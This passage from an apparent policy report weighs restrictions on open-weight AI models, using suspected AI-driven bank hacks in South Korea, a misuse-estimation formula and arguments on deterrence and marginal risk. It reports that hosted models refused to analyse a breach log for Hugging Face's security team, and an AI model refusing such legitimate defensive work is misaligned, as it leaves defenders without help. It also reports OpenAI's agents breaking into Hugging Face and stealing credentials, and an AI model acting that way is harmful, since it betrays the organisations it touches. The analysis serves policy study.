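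The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, which oversees the industry, said only that he could not rule out a role for AI. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that a government official told the news agency AFP that the use of Artex was "highly likely", but that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. NDTV Profit's *Hackers Turn To Chinese AI Agent To Target South Korea's Biggest Banks* reports that the police opened an investigation on 6 October and that early reports did not identify the attackers.

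The evidence that a DeepSeek model was involved is weaker still. The House Homeland Security Committee says a DeepSeek model powered the tool, but it attributes this to "public reports" rather than to its own investigation. The Korean officials quoted in the news coverage mentioned Artex but not DeepSeek. The claim is plausible because a tool like Artex needs a language model to choose its next step, but Korean investigators have not publicly confirmed it.

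Even if the committee is right, it is unclear from its summary whether the attacker used a hosted service or a private copy, so the case can't show whether restrictions on hosts would have helped.

Restrictions on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would probably not have prevented the attack, since neither the Korean officials nor the committee linked it to those models. South Korea's 2025 measures against DeepSeek did not hinder the attacker either, since investigators believed the attacker was abroad.

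The case would also be unusual if it involved an open-weight model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, said that most documented criminal use of AI so far had involved closed models. That may partly reflect record-keeping, since developers have no record of how people misuse private copies of their models.

### Old weaknesses and earlier warnings

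The South Korean attacker mostly avoided the banks' core systems and got into less protected ones, such as those for employees and loan brokers. Regulators blamed weak authentication (checks on who is logging in) and said firms kept too much data and gave too many people access to it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Firms could have fixed these familiar problems without knowing anything about a particular AI model.

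The regulators then had 555 financial firms checked in 12 areas of security and found deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23%. Common deficiencies included missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The regulators did not publish how many of the 130 were among the 16 firms that had been breached, so these figures don't show that a missing update caused any particular breach.

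The firms had been warned about their security but, as far as is publicly known, not about Artex. Shin Jin-chang, the commission's secretary general, said firms were failing to meet basic requirements "despite repeated calls for comprehensive inspections and stronger controls". Some of those calls followed a large data breach at Lotte Card in 2025. Many gaps remained after the warnings, but the warnings may still have helped, because nobody knows how many firms would have had deficiencies without them.

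Security spending doesn't explain much of the difference between the banks either. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security in the previous year. Shinhan accounted for 40.59 billion won of that, close to a third, yet it lost data on more than 25,000 customers, while Hana lost data on 89. Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, were also targeted but reported no leaks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. But NDTV Profit cites a report by the news agency Yonhap that Woori was breached. If Woori's account is right, ordinary defences stopped what was probably the same attacker.

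### What the regulators did next

The commission ordered a review of the whole industry on 2 October, two days after the first breach came to light. On 4 October it told firms to block outside access to any system that didn't need it. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, sent about 500 of them the internet addresses linked to the attacks and gave them until 8 October to complete emergency checks.

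These warnings were far more specific than the NCSC's general advice, and firms could act on them the same day. The regulators had identified about 30 addresses in 12 countries and territories, but a list like this goes out of date quickly because an attacker can rent new addresses.

The Korea Times' *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud* (2026) reports that on 6 October the authorities also warned customers not to trust callers just because the callers knew details such as their income or borrowing limit. Firms had to set up support for affected customers, report suspected fraud immediately and suspend payments involving suspicious accounts. The authorities had confirmed no financial losses by then. Such a warning can reduce harm even after data is stolen, because a thief has to deceive a customer before the data is worth much.

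The number of affected firms more than doubled over the next eight days, but this is poor evidence that the warnings failed, because some firms found breaches when the warnings prompted them to check. KB Kookmin had taken almost 68 hours to detect its breach, so other firms could easily have had intruders without knowing it. A good warning can therefore increase the number of reported attacks while reducing the number that succeed.

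The breaches in late October are more worrying. The brokerage Daishin Securities detected abnormal access to one of its servers on 17 October, three days after the commission announced the results of its checks. It blocked the attacker's addresses immediately, but took until 26 October to confirm that data on 38,490 customers had leaked. Two days later, Daishin, the asset manager Mirae Asset and the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb all publicly reported breaches, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. It is not clear that these attacks were connected to the earlier ones or to AI.

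Most firms rated their own defences as adequate in the emergency checks. The real share with deficiencies may be higher than 23%, because firms may not know about a weakness or may choose not to report it. Outside scans, like those Bitsight uses to measure repairs, would catch some of these unreported weaknesses. The commission also plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security, which would give firms a stronger reason to act on the next warning.

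## Estimating how much misuse a restriction could prevent

Nobody has measured how much misuse of an open-weight model a restriction has prevented, so any estimate depends on assumptions. This section combines them in a simple formula. With the invented inputs used below, removing a model from hubs would prevent about six days' worth of misuse, and making inference providers check their customers would prevent about twelve days' worth.

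### The formula

For each route to the model, let *s* be the route's share of all misuse, *b* the fraction of that misuse the measure blocks, and *k* the fraction of blocked users who give up instead of moving elsewhere. Let *T* be the number of months from the day the measure takes effect until an equivalent, unrestricted model appears. The misuse prevented is

P = T × Σ (s × b × k),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the routes. P is measured in months' worth of misuse. If 100 people a month would otherwise misuse the model and P is 0.5, the measure prevents 50 person-months.

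In the first section's example, where 45 of 60 blocked users moved elsewhere, s and b were both 1 and k was 25%. If an equivalent model arrives after four months, P is one month.

An estimate should count each case of misuse only once. For example, misuse of a derivative hosted on a provider's server counts under the provider, because a rule could stop it there. Private copies should be divided into those people already have and those they would download later, because removing the model from hubs affects only later downloads.

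### Two worked examples

All the percentages in this table are invented. The provider rule makes inference providers in one country check their customers and filter requests.

| How the misuser gets the model | Share of misuse | Hub removal: blocked / give up | Prevented | Provider rule: blocked / give up | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
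| Inference provider | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% / 40% | 9.6% |
| Private copy, already downloaded | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original files, not yet downloaded | 10% | 90% / 30% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Derivative, not yet downloaded | 15% | 50% / 30% | 2.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | About 5% | | 9.6% |

If an equivalent model appears after four months, hub removal prevents 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 months' worth of misuse, or about six days. The provider rule prevents 4 × 0.096 ≈ 0.38 months' worth, or about twelve days.

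Hub removal does worse because only 25% of the misuse in this example depends on a new download. Removal could prevent at most that 25%, even if nobody found another copy.

How much misuse the provider rule would prevent depends on the model's size. If providers handled only 10% of the misuse of GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on a desktop computer, the rule would prevent 2.4% of the model's misuse, or about three days' worth over four months.

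### Which input matters most

Doubling any one input for the provider rule doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table changes one input at a time, again using invented ranges.

| Input to the provider rule | Low | High | Days' worth of misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' share of misuse | 20% | 70% | 6 to 20 |
| Fraction blocked | 30% | 90% | 6 to 17 |
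| Fraction of blocked users who give up | 5% | 80% | 1 to 23 |
| Months until an equivalent model appears | 1 | 6 | 3 to 17 |

The fraction of people who give up has the widest range because the evidence on displacement is poor. Use of Tornado Cash fell by about 72% even though the software kept running, which suggests that many people stop when access becomes risky or inconvenient. But many of those who stopped were probably law-abiding, and people planning a crime may be more persistent.

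The time until an equivalent model appears could easily be shorter than four months. Kimi K3's weights were due 41 days after those of the weaker GLM-5.2, and the still stronger GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. A restriction also prevents misuse only once it takes effect. Suppose an equivalent model appears 120 days after the first one's release, testers need 20 days to publish a finding, and officials need another 60 to impose the provider rule. The rule would then be in force for only 40 days before the equivalent model appears, and would prevent about four days' worth of misuse instead of twelve.

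### Casual and skilled attackers

An average also hides a large difference between attackers. Suppose casual attackers do 70% of their misuse through providers, and 60% of those blocked give up. Skilled attackers mostly run private copies, so they do only 15% through providers, and just 5% of those blocked give up. If the rule blocks 60% of provider misuse in both groups, it prevents

- casual attackers: 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25% of their misuse;
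- skilled attackers: 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5% of their misuse.

If 90% of attackers are casual and every attacker counts equally, the rule prevents about 23% of misuse. If the skilled 10% cause 90% of the damage, it prevents only about 3% of the damage. An official who wants to reduce common fraud could reasonably support the rule even though it would be almost useless against a professional group attacking a power company.

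Tse and colleagues place two groups between ordinary users and organisations with an AI developer's resources: skilled developers who can alter a model on a single server, and professional teams who can retrain it fully. A restriction that only inconveniences the professional teams might stop some of the skilled developers.

Better models could also let casual attackers do more damage. GLM-5.3-Flash built its exploit for Anthropic's researchers with little human help, and Kumari reports that the researchers calculated the $20.40 cost at Z.ai's own prices. If American providers turned a casual attacker away, the attacker could buy the same work cheaply from Z.ai, the model's developer, unless Z.ai also refused.

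### Buying time for defenders

Delaying attackers is more useful if defenders use the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

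She argues that a permanent block is unrealistic because reproducing a particular level of ability gets cheaper every year, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A government trying to keep a fixed ability from everyone would therefore have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

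Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. She doesn't oppose all restrictions. Delaying wide access and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier both lengthen the buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI can do. Tse and colleagues apply this idea to their thresholds for release, so a model that is unacceptable in one society can be acceptable in another with stronger defences.

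The argument strongly supports delaying release. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so defenders, including Project Glasswing's partners, had that long to prepare before a model with comparable exploit-writing ability was openly available. Each extra week of delay would have kept the weights from all outside attackers, skilled and casual.

The argument that restrictions give defenders more time is much weaker for measures taken after release. By the time CAISI published its finding on GLM-5.3, anyone who wanted a copy could already have one. A restriction at that point could delay only people who had no copy and didn't find another source. Defenders would still face the most capable attackers immediately.

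Delaying the remaining attackers could still be useful. Between May and November, the number of Glasswing's open-source reports with a known patch rose by about 100 a month. If that pace continued, a four-month delay would allow time for roughly 400 more patches, though each would help only the people who installed it.

Toner accepts that the buffer might be too short and worries that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to doing this when it trained GLM-5.2's base model further to produce GLM-5.3.

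In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most, and that a government determined to gain more would need ever broader powers over research, releases and access. They would rather put the effort into security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, which helps against attacks with any model. But they accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time. Their objection is stronger against an indefinite ban than against a short delay with an end date.

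### Whether action changes the next release

The formula leaves out deterrence. A developer that sees a government restrict one model might test its next one for longer or decide not to publish the weights.

Even a small effect on the next developer's release could outweigh the direct effect of removing a model from a hub. Suppose action against one model makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the next developer waits three extra months. The expected delay is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 months, compared with 0.2 months from hub removal. It affects every route if the developer offers no public access in the meantime. But if a rival publishes an equivalent model after one month, the benefit falls to 0.1 months.

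There is little evidence that any such deterrence has happened. Z.ai announced its two-week delay a month before CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3, so the finding can't have caused it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI also delayed its gpt-oss release in July 2025 for more safety tests. Developers sometimes wait for their own reasons, so a delay that follows a restriction doesn't prove that the restriction worked.

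Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI that sets out stricter principles. It recommends suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line" and setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues published the framework in November 2026, after the findings on GLM-5.3, but nothing in it attributes the advice to those findings. Z.ai's next release of a model with dangerous abilities will be better evidence of its intentions than the framework.

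Deterrence could also backfire. If Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.3 could be hazardous had led directly to a ban, the next developer would have had a reason to publish fewer scores or refuse testers early access. A rule that treated developers more leniently if they allowed outside testing before release would encourage them to allow it.

A US restriction may also deter only American companies, while Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot could keep releasing open-weight models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that restricting American releases would not slow China's progress and would push the world towards Chinese models. That is a serious objection to a national rule, but it doesn't apply to one that the US and China both enforce.

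### What defenders lose

A restriction stops some people who are trying to prevent attacks. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

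The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the hosted models Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyse it. The team used GLM-5.2, running on its own servers, to reconstruct the attack, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

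Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face this tool. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering such a ban for open-source models at the time.

The harm to defenders depends heavily on the measure. A rule on inference providers would not have stopped Hugging Face, because it ran the model itself. Removal from hubs would not have affected a company that already had the files, but it could have hurt one that tried to download them during an attack. Defenders are also more likely than criminals to obey a ban, so k may be higher for defenders.

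Suppose a restriction prevents ten attacks a month but leaves 500 security teams without a model they need. If one in 50 of those teams would have used the model to stop an attack that month, ten attacks that would have been stopped now succeed, and the restriction has no net benefit. Nobody knows the true proportion, and Hugging Face may not be representative because it has unusual expertise and a business built on open models.

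Defenders may also have alternatives to open-weight models. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models, and Hugging Face joined it after the breach, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. If companies could get such access before an attack, losing an open-weight model would harm them less. They would still have to send sensitive data to the provider, which Hugging Face wanted to avoid. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready on their own servers, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

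### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for judging an open-weight model only by the danger it adds. It argues that a model that helps criminals do something they can already do adds little risk, however alarming its answers look. It recommends that an assessment identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then examine what risk the open model adds and how easily society can defend against it. The assessment should also state its assumptions.

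A review that applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, but it did not say they were wrong.

In the formula, k is close to zero when the marginal risk is low. An attacker who loses GLM-5.3 might use Kimi K3, a jailbroken hosted model or ordinary hacking software, and do nearly as much damage. The measure would then prevent almost no damage while inconveniencing every legitimate user.

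Kapoor and colleagues tested their approach on software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use them too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual deepfakes because open image models had made it much easier to produce fake images of a particular person. They considered a crackdown on models designed to make such deepfakes feasible and justified.

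The 2024 paper's conclusion about hacking is now a poor guide to GLM-5.3, because it concerned finding flaws, while the model improved most at exploiting them. According to Z.ai's figures, as given in the German report *GLM-5.3*, the score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose from 77.2 to 84.5. On ExploitGym, which tests exploiting them, the score with a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105. The 2024 paper also explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone using its conclusion today should check whether these assumptions still hold.

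A second difficulty is that each release becomes part of the comparison for the next one, which Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, decided that it was not substantially worse than existing models, and so published the weights. If regulators accept any model that adds less than 10% to the existing danger, and each new model adds 5%, every model passes, but after 12 releases the danger has grown by about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8).

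Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, which would show when the total risk had become unacceptable. Restricting the twelfth model would still be ineffective while the other eleven remained available, so the marginal-risk argument would continue to count against acting on that model alone.

### The argument that restrictions hide misuse

In his 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make matters worse. He says people who lose access move to where governments can no longer oversee them, perhaps to foreign providers or private copies.

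The formula counts a displaced user as no change, but by this argument displacement can be a loss. In the provider example, the rule blocks 24 of every 100 misusers, and about 10 of them give up. Suppose that without the rule, the providers would have caught a quarter of the 24, or six people, in time to prevent harm. The rule then stops only about four more people than the providers would have, not ten. If the providers would have caught half, or 12, the rule would make things worse. This kind of rule helps only if more of the blocked misusers give up than the providers would have caught.

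Restrictions also especially hurt countries with little computing power of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries had the chips needed for AI. For the other countries, a small downloaded model may be the only alternative to sending their data abroad.

The evidence for displacement is less direct. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many others complied or what attackers do when they lose a model.

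Many small providers may catch very little misuse, especially if they keep no logs. If so, a government loses little oversight when their customers leave.

Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He would prefer to build controls into AI chips so that authorities could verify how people use the chips. But older chips without these controls would keep running for years, so this would be a poor way to deal with GLM-5.3. He argues that chip controls need only make evasion harder and more expensive, not impossible. Restrictions on hubs and providers should be judged by the same standard.

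His argument is strongest against outright bans. He expects more people to stay within reach of oversight if a restriction leaves them a legal, monitored way to use the technology. A rule that let providers keep offering GLM-5.3 to customers they had checked would leave people such an option.
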